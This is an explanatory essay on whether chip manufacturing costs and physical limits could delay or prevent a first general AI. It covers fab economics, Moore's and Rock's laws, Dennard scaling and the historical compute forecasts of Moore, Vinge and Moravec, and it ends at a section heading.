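# Could chip economics and manufacturing limits keep general AI from starting?

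## What the argument claims

According to the hardware-bottleneck argument, physical or economic limits on computer chips could stop anyone from gathering the computing power needed for a first general AI, meaning a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Developers build the leading AI systems by running very large amounts of data through very large numbers of chips. *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, reports an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the computation used to build the most advanced models grew about 100-million-fold between 2012 and 2023. Better chips supplied part of that growth. If chips stop improving, or if chip factories become too expensive to build, the growth might end before there is enough computing power for general AI.

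Set out as steps, the argument runs:

1. A first general AI needs at least some number of operations, R.
2. Chip progress will stall, because physics forbids smaller parts or because nobody can earn back the cost of making them.
3. Budgets and factories are finite.
4. So the computing power that anyone can attain, A, stays below R.

A stall and a finite budget limit A, but they do not show that those limits are below R. Showing that requires numbers, which depend on how companies make chips and what they pay to do it.

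### Making a chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon that can hold many billions of transistors, which are electrical switches. Engineers first design the chip, using specialised software to lay out the transistors and the wires between them. According to an account quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law*, an online essay on chip factories, hundreds of engineers spent five years on Intel's Pentium 4, a processor released in 2000 with 42 million transistors. Many firms only design chips and send the finished design to a contract manufacturer, the largest of which is TSMC in Taiwan.

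The factory, or fab, makes chips on wafers, which are round slices of silicon with room for many copies of the design. In lithography, a machine shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Solvents then strip away what the light did not touch, which leaves one layer of the circuit. The fab repeats this cycle for each layer, and a wafer can take months to finish. The Asterisk article describes two physical limits on making circuits smaller. Light cannot draw features much smaller than its own wavelength, so manufacturers have moved to shorter wavelengths at enormous cost. And in a small enough transistor, the random jostling of molecules carries as much energy as the switching signal, so the switch flips by itself. The article's forecast was that silicon would reach both limits around 2030, though other materials might push the second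 one back.

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and a speck of dust or a slightly drifting machine lowers it. Defects do the most harm to large chips. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, compares an iPhone processor of 88 square millimetres with Nvidia's A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for AI work, which covers 826. One fatal flaw in an A100 therefore wastes over nine times as much silicon. GPUs do many calculations in parallel and are now the main kind of chip used for AI.

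The last stage is packaging, in which the manufacturer cuts up the wafer, mounts the working chips and connects them to power and memory. A processor sits idle while it waits for data from memory. According to Asterisk, the arithmetic speed of processors rose 90,000-fold over twenty years, while the speed of the link to ordinary memory rose only 30-fold. High-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor, provides a faster link. In 2023 it cost up to $120 per gigabyte, against about $3 for ordinary memory, and heat buildup limits how many layers a stack can have.

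### Why a fab needs so many customers

A typical fab costs about $10 billion and takes three to five years to build, according to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, and it holds 1,200 tools that each cost millions. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* puts the cost of the most advanced plants at as much as $20 billion. The building accounts for only 20 to 30 percent of a plant's cost, according to Quartz (2026); most of the rest goes on equipment.

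Nearly all of this money is spent before the first chip ships. TSMC warns investors in its *2024 Annual Report* that its fabs are largely fixed-cost assets, whose costs do not fall when customers order less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a $20 billion fab must repay its cost over five years, or $4 billion a year. If it processes 600,000 wafers a year, it must recover about $6,700 per wafer, or roughly $110 per processor if each wafer yields 60 working ones. If it finds buyers for only 6,000 wafers a year, it must recover about $11,000 per processor, before labor and electricity.

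Full fabs are correspondingly profitable. Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, said on an earnings call that the company's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) had risen to 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because of lower costs and fuller use of capacity (Statementdog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). Building fabs is risky because TSMC must commit the money years before it can fill them, based on a forecast of demand. It planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026, according to MarketBeat's (2026) summary of an earlier call.

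Two rules of thumb describe how these costs and benefits have changed. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, first described it in 1965 as a yearly doubling of the number of components at which the cost per component was lowest, so price was part of the law from the start. Rock's law, also known as Moore's second law, is the observation that the cost of a leading fab doubles about every four years. Moore credited it to Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, according to a 2003 article quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law*.

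Rock's law is less alarming when combined with Moore's law. Over four years the components on a chip quadruple while the fab's price doubles, so if the new fab makes as many chips as its predecessor, the fab cost per component halves. *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) made this case with industry data showing that transistors had become cheaper even as fabs grew more expensive. But each new fab has to bring its owner twice the revenue of the last one, so sales must grow about 19 percent a year for as long as Rock's law holds. An economic stall occurs when the market cannot grow that fast, or when the newest process no longer makes transistors cheaper. Asterisk, using figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, dates the end of falling transistor costs to 2011, although the number of transistors that fit on a chip kept rising.

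TSMC makes chips for phones, cars and consumer electronics as well as for AI, and all of these buyers help pay for the same factories. The economic version of the argument therefore requires the whole market for advanced chips to be too small to pay for them, which is a much stronger claim than that AI research alone cannot pay for a factory.

### The formula

Computing power in this debate comes in two units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations done each second. The amounts are so large that writers use powers of ten: 1e26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The computing power that a buyer can attain is then

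A = money spent on chips × FLOP/s per dollar × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of running.

This is a standard estimation method with the budget made explicit. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues multiply training time, number of processors, peak speed and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the processors achieve in practice. Dividing the budget by the price of a chip gives the number of processors. Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies the method to ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. At a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30 percent, that comes to 8.1e21 FLOP. Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent utilisation, because chips wait for memory and for one another.

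The following example uses invented round numbers. A developer spends $1 billion on about 33,000 chips, which cost $30,000 each and can do 1e15 FLOP/s. Running at 40 percent of peak for 100 days, they perform about 1.2e26 FLOP, some 14,000 times the ImageGPT figure. If a first general AI required 1e29 FLOP, the developer would need about 870 times as much computation, or 29 million chips costing $870 billion at the same price per chip.

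*Report on Frontier Model Training* counts the purchase of all the hardware as the cost of a model, whereas most analysts count only the rent for the duration of the run. With the invented numbers, if chips last four years, a 100-day run uses up only about 7 percent of their value, or $70 million. A single developer can pay just the smaller sum, but only if somebody has already bought the chips, so the purchase price is the relevant cost when asking whether the computing power can exist at all.

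Multiplying the budget by 870 also assumes that nothing else changes, which may be wrong. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a thousandfold increase would likely cost at least a thousand times more. Utilisation is one reason the cost could be higher. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024) simulated training runs too large for anyone to test and found that, with most current technology, moving data takes up more of the time and utilisation starts to fall at about 1e28 FLOP, a tenth the size of a 1e29 run.

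### Ways to close the gap

Changing any term in the formula could lower the cost of reaching R. If chips deliver ten times the speed per dollar, the cost falls from $870 billion to $87 billion. Running them for a year instead of 100 days brings it to about $24 billion. If better methods then cut R itself by a factor of ten, the cost is $2.4 billion. No single change would be enough for a developer with a few billion dollars, but all three together would be. The argument's conclusion therefore holds only if such changes combined don't lower the cost enough and nobody is willing to spend more.

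There are grounds for doubting each of them. Training runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. The largest models already trained for months in 2023, and Asterisk doubted that firms would find it profitable to spend years on one. Longer runs also account for part of the past growth in training computation. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the computation used to train leading models grew 4.8 times a year, but the amount that the same clusters could have done in a fixed one-year run grew only 3.2 times a year. Raising utilisation from 40 percent to a perfect 100 would gain only a factor of 2.5.

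Further gains in speed per dollar are harder to rule out, because they do not depend only on smaller transistors. Manufacturers can stack circuits in layers, join several small chips into one large processor, or drop functions that AI does not use. In 2023 Asterisk allowed for at least a tenfold gain in density by 2030 from stacking and advanced packaging, and up to another tenfold gain in speed from specialised designs. Developers can also use more chips, which Epoch AI says accounts for between 40 and 48 percent of the growth in training computation. That growth can continue after chip design has stalled, as long as buyers have money and fabs have capacity.

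A defender of the argument could fairly reply that the terms of the formula are not independent, so one physical obstacle can worsen two of them at once. Slow memory, for instance, lowers utilisation and also pushes developers towards expensive stacked memory, which raises the price of each useful operation. The combined effect would still have to outweigh larger budgets and a falling R.

### Delay, prevention and price

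So far, R has referred to training, the computation that produces a model. Running the finished model is called inference, and it needs its own chips for as long as the model works. The starting threshold is the computing power needed to both train and run a first general AI, whatever the price. The human-cost threshold is stricter, because general AI reaches it only when its work costs no more than paying a person to do it.

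Suppose a general AI needs 1e18 FLOP/s to work at human speed. That would take 2,500 of the same invented chips, at a cost of $75 million. Spread over four years of continuous running, this comes to about $2,100 an hour before electricity. No employer would pay that rate to replace an accountant, but a government or a large company could easily pay it to have the first such system in the world.

Since a limit on chips can also either delay a threshold or rule it out, the argument can make four different claims.

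| | Delay | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Starting threshold | The first general AI arrives later than it would have with better chips | Nobody ever builds and runs one |
| Human-cost threshold | General AI costs more than people for some years, then no more than they do | General AI never works for what a person would be paid |

Writers often fail to distinguish delay from prevention. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* summarizes the pessimistic argument, which it rejects, as concluding that AI cannot advance much further through scaling, "certainly not soon, and possibly not ever". "Not soon" and "not ever" need very different evidence. Delay requires only that A stay below R for a while, whereas prevention requires that A have a permanent ceiling, that R have a floor that no improvement in method can lower, and that the ceiling be below the floor. A stall in chip design does not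 put a permanent ceiling on A, because fabs can keep making the same chips and owners can add them to the ones they have.

Most careful versions of the argument conclude only that AI will come later. *Slowing Moore's Law* argues that regulating fabs could postpone brain emulation, the simulation of a whole human brain on a computer. The most pessimistic scenario in Asterisk's article is also a delay. If memory speed kept to its old trend and developers refused to let the time lost to memory more than double, training computation could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, which "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in August 2025, but the name doesn't show how much computation went into it. The simulations in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* are better evidence against the scenario, because in them utilisation starts to fall only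 at well over a hundred times the computation that Asterisk's figures imply for GPT-4, the leading model when the article appeared.

If nobody can build a general AI, then none will ever work for a human wage. But a proof that general AI must always cost $2,100 an hour would not show that nobody can reach the starting threshold.

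## Rising factory costs and the first warnings, 1965–1998

### From cheap components to expensive factories

Moore based his law on how the number of components in a circuit affects the cost of each component. In 1965 a simple circuit cost about the same to make and package however many components it had, so adding more made each one cheaper. But each addition also increased the chance of a defect, and beyond a certain number the cost of ruined circuits exceeded the savings. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, wrote that the cost per component was lowest in circuits with 50 components. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when a component would cost a tenth as much, and 65,000 by 1975.

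A small model with invented numbers reproduces the pattern. If a circuit costs $10 to make and each component has a 2 percent chance of ruining it, the cost per component of a working circuit with n components is

c(n) = $10 / (n × 0.98^n).

That comes to $1.22 per component in a circuit with 10 components, 55 cents with 50 and 75 cents with 100. If better equipment cuts the chance of a defect to 0.1 percent, the cost per component is lowest with 1,000 components, at less than 3 cents.

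Moore drew his trend through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He saw no physical obstacle to continuing it for ten years. His reservations were about design. Engineering a large circuit is expensive, so the maker has to spread the cost over many identical copies or find a way to automate the work.

By 1995, Moore was worried about the cost of factories. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) told a conference of lithography engineers that a production tool had cost about $12,000 when Intel started in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. Wafers had grown to 16 times their former area, but the tools processed hardly any more of them per hour, so the price of a tool relative to the silicon it handled had risen about sixtyfold. Chipmakers had absorbed the increase because they were fitting thousands of times more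 components into the same area. They had also raised yields and kept their equipment busier, but Moore thought there was little left to gain from either. Plants under construction, sized for about 5,000 wafers a week, would cost more than $2 billion, and he expected work on the first $3 billion plant to start by 1998.

Moore worried more about revenue. Chip sales had been about 0.1 percent of world output in 1986, and at their rate of growth they would reach 1 percent by about 2005, 10 percent by about 2025 and all of it by mid-century. Since that was impossible, sales growth would have to slow while costs kept compounding. Moore doubted that the industry could get much beyond 1 percent, and he concluded that the rate of progress would be "controlled from financial realities". He predicted slower progress but gave no date for a halt, saying he had learned not to predict an insurmountable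 roadblock.

### Vinge's world without a singularity

Moore wrote about the chip industry, but two years earlier Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had considered what a stall in hardware would mean for AI. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that people would create greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030, and that existing ways of understanding the world would then stop working. He called this event the singularity, and he also described a future in which it never happens.

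That future depends on how much computing a brain does. At a 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of it. Another minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than most researchers believed, and that the machines of 1992 might therefore fall short by a factor of ten billion. If so, Vinge wrote, performance curves might begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvement, leaving the world with very powerful hardware that it could not improve.

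At one doubling every two years, a shortfall of ten orders of magnitude would take about 33 doublings, or 66 years, to close, so it does not by itself rule out general AI. In Vinge's scenario, general AI never starts because progress also stops, for the reason Moore had raised in 1965. Chips become so complex that nobody can design the next one without help from machines, and the machines are not good enough to help.

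Design did become very expensive. The Fab's *Running Faster*, a chapter of an online history of the chip industry that names no author, cites estimates by International Business Strategies that an average design cost about $40 million for the 28-nanometre process of the early 2010s and $590 million for the 3-nanometre process. Most of the money goes on verification, which means checking the design before manufacture and the chip afterwards. Intel revised one server chip six times over almost three years before selling it in volume. Even so, engineers and their software now complete designs with tens of billions of transistors, so the barrier Vinge described did not appear when he thought it might. Processor clock speeds did level off in the early 2000s, but because of heat, after Dennard scaling ended. Under that rule, smaller transistors used proportionally less power.

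Vinge also mentioned that researchers could get around a hardware shortage by accepting an artificial mind that thinks slowly. He considered this far-fetched because he expected them to make many false starts on the software and to need machines substantially more powerful than a brain before they got it right.

### Moravec's estimate

Most people at the 1992 workshop agreed with an estimate by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He set out a later version of his reasoning in *When will computer hardware match the human brain* (Moravec, 1998). He measured computers in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) and began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job.

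1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each carries a signal about an edge or a movement in one patch of the image.
2. The retina processes about ten such images a second, which makes 10 million detections.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina.
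5. Matching the brain therefore takes about 100 million MIPS, or 1e14 instructions a second.

The fourth step matters most, and Moravec could have scaled by neurons instead of volume. He gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would put the brain at 1 million MIPS, less than the largest supercomputers of 1998 could do. A critic could also argue that his figure of 100 million MIPS is too low. It allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec conceded was probably too little to simulate a cell that can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in that second. He was assuming efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Anyone who thought that single neurons were powerful computers would reject that assumption, and later estimates of the brain's computing power still differ by several orders of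 magnitude.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, so the chess comparison is weak support for his estimate.

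On these figures, the supercomputers of 1998, at a few million MIPS, were already within a factor of a hundred of a human mind, and Moravec expected their successors to be more than powerful enough within a decade. He didn't expect AI that soon, because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to develop "one ersatz-human" when millions of people were available for much less. Supercomputers would instead keep running physical simulations, which no person could do. Human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. In the terms used earlier, he expected hardware for the starting threshold by about 2008 but dated general AI by something close to the human-cost threshold.

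The date allowed for somewhat slower progress. Moravec reported that an AI program in 1998 typically had about 500 MIPS to work with, so reaching 100 million MIPS required nearly 18 more doublings. At the yearly doubling he saw in the late 1990s, that would take until about 2016. Doubling every 18 months would take until 2024, and doubling every two years would take until 2033.

Moravec's economic reasoning is weaker than his arithmetic, because he treats the supercomputer as producing a single worker. Elsewhere in the paper he described large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, that would train a program once and copy it into any number of robots. A buyer who expects to make copies has a much better reason to spend $20 million on the first. Moravec could have answered that in 1998 every copy would have needed its own $20 million machine to run on. That would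 be a good reason not to deploy such a system widely, but it gives little reason to expect that nobody would build one.

The V100 chip, which dates from 2017, has a peak speed about a quarter above Moravec's figure of 1e14 operations a second, if one arithmetic operation counts as one instruction. Moravec believed that computers would go on having about a megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and he put the brain's storage at 100 million megabytes. A V100 has at most 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less. Nobody has run a general AI on one, which may mean that his speed estimate is too low, or that the memory and the software were the harder parts.

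### Two rounds of warnings

Moravec knew that his forecast depended on decades of further chip progress, and that experienced engineers had often predicted that this progress would end. He described two waves of such predictions.

In the mid-1970s the finest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, barely more than the wavelength of the light used to print them. Engineers warned that components would soon contain so few of the impurity atoms that determine their behaviour that random variation would spoil most components. They also warned that neighbouring wires would interfere with one another, and that chips would produce too much heat and need too many external connections. Stronger electric fields were already making atoms creep through the crystal, and radiation was erasing small memory cells.

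Manufacturers solved these problems with light of shorter wavelength, a more precise way of implanting impurities, lower voltages, better insulation and improved heat sinks. Moravec wrote that most of these solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, while factory engineers worried about the processes they knew. Moore recalled, however, that radiation from the packaging put an end to one type of memory, the charge-coupled device. Intel was about to announce a larger one, and Moore had counted on such chips when he revised his law in 1975. He had forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year until about 1980 and every two years after that, but without these memories the slowdown began at once.

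The second wave of warnings came in 1996, after progress had slowed. Ross (2003), using industry data compiled by the economist G. Dan Hutcheson, reports that component counts doubled every 22 months in the decade to 1985 but every 32 months in the decade to 1995. Moravec summarised the new warnings without naming the articles. The warnings were that new plants were approaching "a prohibitive billion dollars", features were nearing the wavelength of ultraviolet light, electrons would soon leak through transistors by quantum tunnelling, and dense wiring would slow signals down.

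One likely early warning is Hutcheson (1996), *Technology and Economics in the Semiconductor Industry*, written with his father Jerry for the January issue of Scientific American. Its subtitle said that the days of runaway growth might be numbered. The computer columnist Pountain (1996), in *Idealog 18*, read the article as an argument that a limit might at last be in sight. But Hutcheson, in Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, remembers the magazine asking for the case that Moore's law would continue. The passages he quotes fit both accounts. They describe earlier obstacles that chipmakers had overcome, but also say that a permanent rise in the cost of storing a bit would change how the industry does business. The article put the cost of two new Intel plants at $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion. About two decades later, Hutcheson wrote that companies were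 spending ten times as much and "still, there's no economic barrier".

The first of Moravec's two replies to the warnings of 1996 was that cheaper plants could make the same circuits, in smaller numbers and at a higher price each. Companies built huge plants because they were competing to sell at the lowest price, so he saw the billion-dollar factory as a sign of success.

This has not held for the most advanced chips. Features at 7 nanometres and below generally require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of such short wavelength that the machines need mirrors instead of lenses. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them. The Fab puts the first production models at about $180 million each, and even a small plant would need at least one, plus a full set of other tools. By the same account, a 7-nanometre plant had to process 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month to earn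 back its cost. That is about twice the output of the plants Moore described in 1995, and on larger wafers. A government or company that didn't need a profit could still pay for a smaller plant. Moravec's reply therefore works better for the starting threshold than for the human-cost threshold, which a higher price per chip makes harder to reach.

His second reply was that laboratories already had new devices that could take over if the transistor failed. He had most hope for quantum dots and single-electron transistors, which switch by the interference of electron waves and work better as they shrink. He thought they might pack in more than a thousand times as many components as the circuits of his day. He also expected them to start appearing in commercial chips within about a decade, but quantum-dot logic has not replaced the transistor.

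Other laboratory ideas did reach the factory. Intel adopted the FinFET, a transistor whose channel stands up from the silicon as a fin, in about 2011. Samsung followed in 2022 with a design in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides, after about fifteen years of development. In 1995 Moore could see no way for conventional optics to make features smaller than 0.18 micrometres, but lithography engineers went well below that by putting water between lens and wafer and exposing each pattern several times, which delayed the change to extreme ultraviolet until 2018. Moravec correctly predicted that substitutes would come, but not which ones. The record supports his general view that investment overcomes technical obstacles, although each solution has tended to cost more than the last.

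### What became of Rock's law

If a leading fab cost $1 billion in 1996 and the price doubled every four years, in line with Rock's law, a new fab would cost about $180 billion in 2026, after seven and a half doublings.

The International Center for Law and Economics (2026) puts the cost of a leading-edge plant at $10 billion to $20 billion. The Fab's *Logarithmic curves* gives higher figures of $28 billion for a 2-nanometre fab and budgets of $25 billion to $30 billion each for new plants that Samsung is building in South Korea and TSMC is building in Arizona. The Fab is a secondary source, but older reports roughly agree with its cost series. Fortune's *Intel's $10 Billion Gamble*, from about 2002, describes a $10 billion plan for four fabs, or $2.5 billion each, and GlobalSpec's *Who Will Fund Development* (2008) puts the cost of a new fab at $3 billion to $5 billion.

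| Year | $1 billion in 1996, doubling every four years | Reported cost of a leading fab |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $2.8 billion | $2 billion to $2.5 billion (The Fab, Fortune) |
| 2008 | $8 billion | $3 billion to $5 billion (The Fab, GlobalSpec) |
| 2014 | $23 billion | $8 billion (The Fab) |
| 2020 | $64 billion | $15 billion (The Fab) |
| 2026 | $181 billion | $10 billion to $30 billion (International Center for Law and Economics, The Fab) |

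Even the highest current figure is only a sixth of the projection, and it would mean that costs have doubled about every six years since 1996. Starting from the $2 billion plants that Moore described in 1995 would raise the projection to more than $400 billion.

Part of the explanation is that the four-year rule averages two very different periods. The Fab's figures run from about $4 million in the early 1970s to $200 million in 1980 and $28 billion in 2025. The cost doubled about every four years over the whole span, but it doubled in well under two years during the 1970s and has taken about six years since 1980. Projections that applied the long-run average from 1996 onwards therefore carried forward a period of rapid growth that had already ended.

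Factories also found ways to get more from their equipment, despite Moore's doubts. In the early 2000s the industry moved from wafers 200 millimetres across to 300. According to New Electronics' *The economics of chip manufacture on advanced technologies*, this doubled the number of chips per wafer while operating costs rose by much less, so each chip cost about 30 percent less on average. The long life of conventional optics also postponed the most expensive change of equipment, the move to extreme ultraviolet machines, by many years. Factory costs have risen faster since that change. In The Fab's series, they doubled about every seven years between 2002 and 2011, and in a little over five between 2018 and 2025. The Fab attributes this mainly to the new machines, but the cause seems broader, because by its own numbers a full plant has ten to twenty of them, which at $180 million each comes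 to less than a fifth of a $20 billion fab.

The remaining reason is that companies decide what to build, and they do not build a plant that cannot earn back its cost. An industry short of revenue will order smaller plants or wait longer between generations, and the recorded price of a fab will then rise more slowly. The figures would look much the same whether Moore's financial realities had limited spending or companies had succeeded in controlling costs, so the failure of the $180 billion projection does not prove that money never held chips back.

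If the cost of a fab doubles every six years, sales have to grow about 12 percent a year to keep up, compared with 19 percent under Rock's law. This weakens the claim that factory costs would soon outrun any possible market. The industry could also afford $180 billion. At the rate of spending it plans for 2026, TSMC alone would spend that much on plants and equipment in a little over three years. Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025) reports that such spending typically takes 30 to 50 percent of the company's revenue, so the amount TSMC can spend still depends on how many chips its customers buy.

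More and more of those customers want chips for AI. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, an analysis by the technology consultancy Creative Strategies, argues that AI gave chipmakers a new reason to develop smaller transistors after the old one, falling cost per transistor, had weakened. Without demand from AI, the consultancy thinks, the industry would probably have met a much harder ceiling. If that is right, spending on AI helps determine how far chips improve, and the factory-cost limit in the hardware-bottleneck argument depends partly on how much people will pay for AI.

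## Slower chips and fewer chipmakers, 2004–2022

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Until about 2004, each new generation of chips had transistors that were both smaller and faster, and the chip ran no hotter. This was Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how many times a second it switches. Suppose engineers make every dimension of a transistor 30 percent smaller and lower the voltage by 30 percent as well. The capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast, so its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. It also covers half the area. Twice as many transistors then fit on the chip, and each square millimetre gives off as much heat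 as before.

Leakage current put an end to this. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, and engineers had to lower the threshold along with the supply voltage to keep the transistor fast. But a transistor never turns off completely, and lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt lets roughly ten times as much current or more leak through while it is off. The insulation under the gate had also become only a few atoms thick, and electrons were tunnelling through it, as predicted in 1996. By the early 2000s leakage was wasting a large part of a processor's power, so chipmakers almost stopped lowering the voltage.

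At a fixed voltage, the same shrink multiplies each transistor's power by 0.7 × 1.4, or about 1, so its power barely changes. Because twice as many transistors fit in the same area, the heat doubles with every generation. If the clock speed also stays fixed, the heat rises by only 40 percent per generation, which is easier to handle with better cooling and more careful design. Chipmakers held clock speeds down, and Asterisk describes them as flat since 2004.

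Chipmakers still had twice as many transistors to use in each generation, and they used many of them to put several processor cores on one chip. How much the extra cores help depends on how much of a program has to run in sequence. If a tenth of the work does, a hundred cores finish it only about nine times as fast as one core. If only a thousandth does, they finish it 91 times as fast. Graphics and neural networks are closer to the second case. A GPU computes many pixels at once, and training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, where a chip can compute many entries of the result at the same time. The arithmetic speed of GPUs went on doubling about every two years, according to Asterisk, but the chips also gave off more heat. Epoch AI puts the power draw of a single AI chip at around 1,000 watts.

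### Whether Moore's law ended

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has talked of Moore's law failing. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* (2021) found that transistor density was still growing on its old trend. Both could be right, because people use "Moore's law" for several different trends.

| Measure | Record | Did the trend stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | Doubled every 2.5 years over five decades | Not by 2021 |
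| Cost per transistor | Fell until the 28-nanometre process (Asterisk) | In 2011 |
| Clock speed | Rose until 2004 (Asterisk) | In 2004 |
| Heat per unit of area | Roughly constant under Dennard scaling, then rising | In the mid-2000s |
| Arithmetic speed of a GPU | Doubles about every two years (Asterisk) | Not by 2023 |
| Price and capacity of ordinary memory | Improved exponentially until about 2010 | About 2010 |

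Two chips support the density figure. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimetres in 1971, and Apple's iPhone processor of 2020 had 11.8 billion on 88 square millimetres. Density therefore rose about 700,000-fold in 49 years, or one doubling every two and a half years. The 2021 essay also gives a rise of more than 30-million-fold over 50 years, but that would require a doubling every two years and is probably a mistake.

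CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded instead that density was taking longer and longer to double. The disagreement is hard to settle from a chart covering half a century. If the doubling time had lengthened from two and a half years to three during the 2010s, density would have risen tenfold in that decade instead of sixteenfold. On a logarithmic chart showing a 700,000-fold rise, the difference would take up less than 4 percent of the height.

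Measured by price, Moore's law ended in 2011, but the evidence for this date is weaker because it comes from one consultancy's estimates. *Slowing Moore's Law* reproduces a consultant's 2012 forecast that supports it, in which a logic gate, the small group of transistors that performs one logical step, would cost more on the 20-nanometre process than on the 28-nanometre one. But the 2021 essay found that the gaming performance per dollar of high-end GPUs kept rising, even though they needed about as many transistors as ever for a given arithmetic speed. That is hard to explain if transistors had stopped getting cheaper, unless sellers accepted lower margins or games were benefiting from something other than arithmetic speed.

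Memory stalled for a different reason, the difficulty of shrinking its capacitors. Each bit in ordinary memory is stored as a charge in a tiny capacitor, which needs enough surface area to hold a charge the chip can read reliably. To shrink a capacitor's footprint, manufacturers have to make it taller. According to the essay's forecast, capacitors would become about a hundred times as tall as they are wide.

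The hardware-bottleneck argument depends on speed per dollar, so it matters more to the argument that transistors stopped getting cheaper than that clock speeds stopped rising. When transistor costs are flat, a given budget buys more computing power only if designers get more out of each transistor. Higher density alone would let a company fit the same computing power into fewer chips, for about the same money.

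### What each doubling costs in research

The industry kept density growing by spending far more on research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wage of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. They assumed that the number of transistors on a processor doubled every two years over the same period. They defined research productivity as that growth rate divided by the number of researchers, so productivity fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of about 6.8 percent a year.

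The size of the fall in research productivity depends on which research is counted. Bloom and colleagues found an 8-fold fall when they counted only the part of each firm's spending that matched its share of semiconductor patents, and a 352-fold fall when they counted only Intel and AMD. The larger figure is a poor guide to the industry because much of the measured increase in research reflects Intel's growth. In 1971 Intel was three years old and accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research. Data that left out research by firms that later disappeared would also exaggerate the increase, so the economists took care to include early leaders such as Fairchild. If Moore's law has slowed recently, the true fall in productivity would be larger than these estimates.

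These results partly support Vinge's 1993 fear that chips would become too complex for people to design. The work did get harder, but he underestimated how far money and partial automation could keep up with it. An 18-fold rise over the 21 or so doublings between 1971 and 2014 means that each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. The spending covers manufacturing processes and equipment as well as circuit design, so it doesn't show how much harder design itself became. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes a 2005 account which reported that the hours spent validating a chip had grown by 90 percent per million transistors, while those spent on logic design had grown by only 17 percent, largely because engineers had automated more of it.

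He might still be proved right if research funding stopped growing. If research effort had stayed at its 2014 level and each doubling had continued to need 14 percent more work than the last, the next doubling would have taken 2.3 years and the tenth nearly eight. All ten would have taken about 45 years instead of 20. On these assumptions, progress would slow considerably but continue unless it reached a physical limit.

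Keeping to the two-year pace requires research effort to grow by about 7 percent a year, on top of any rise in researchers' pay, and chip sales have to pay for both. *Slowing Moore's Law* puts the industry's research spending at around $30 billion in 2009, or 17 percent of its revenue.

### From twenty chipmakers to three

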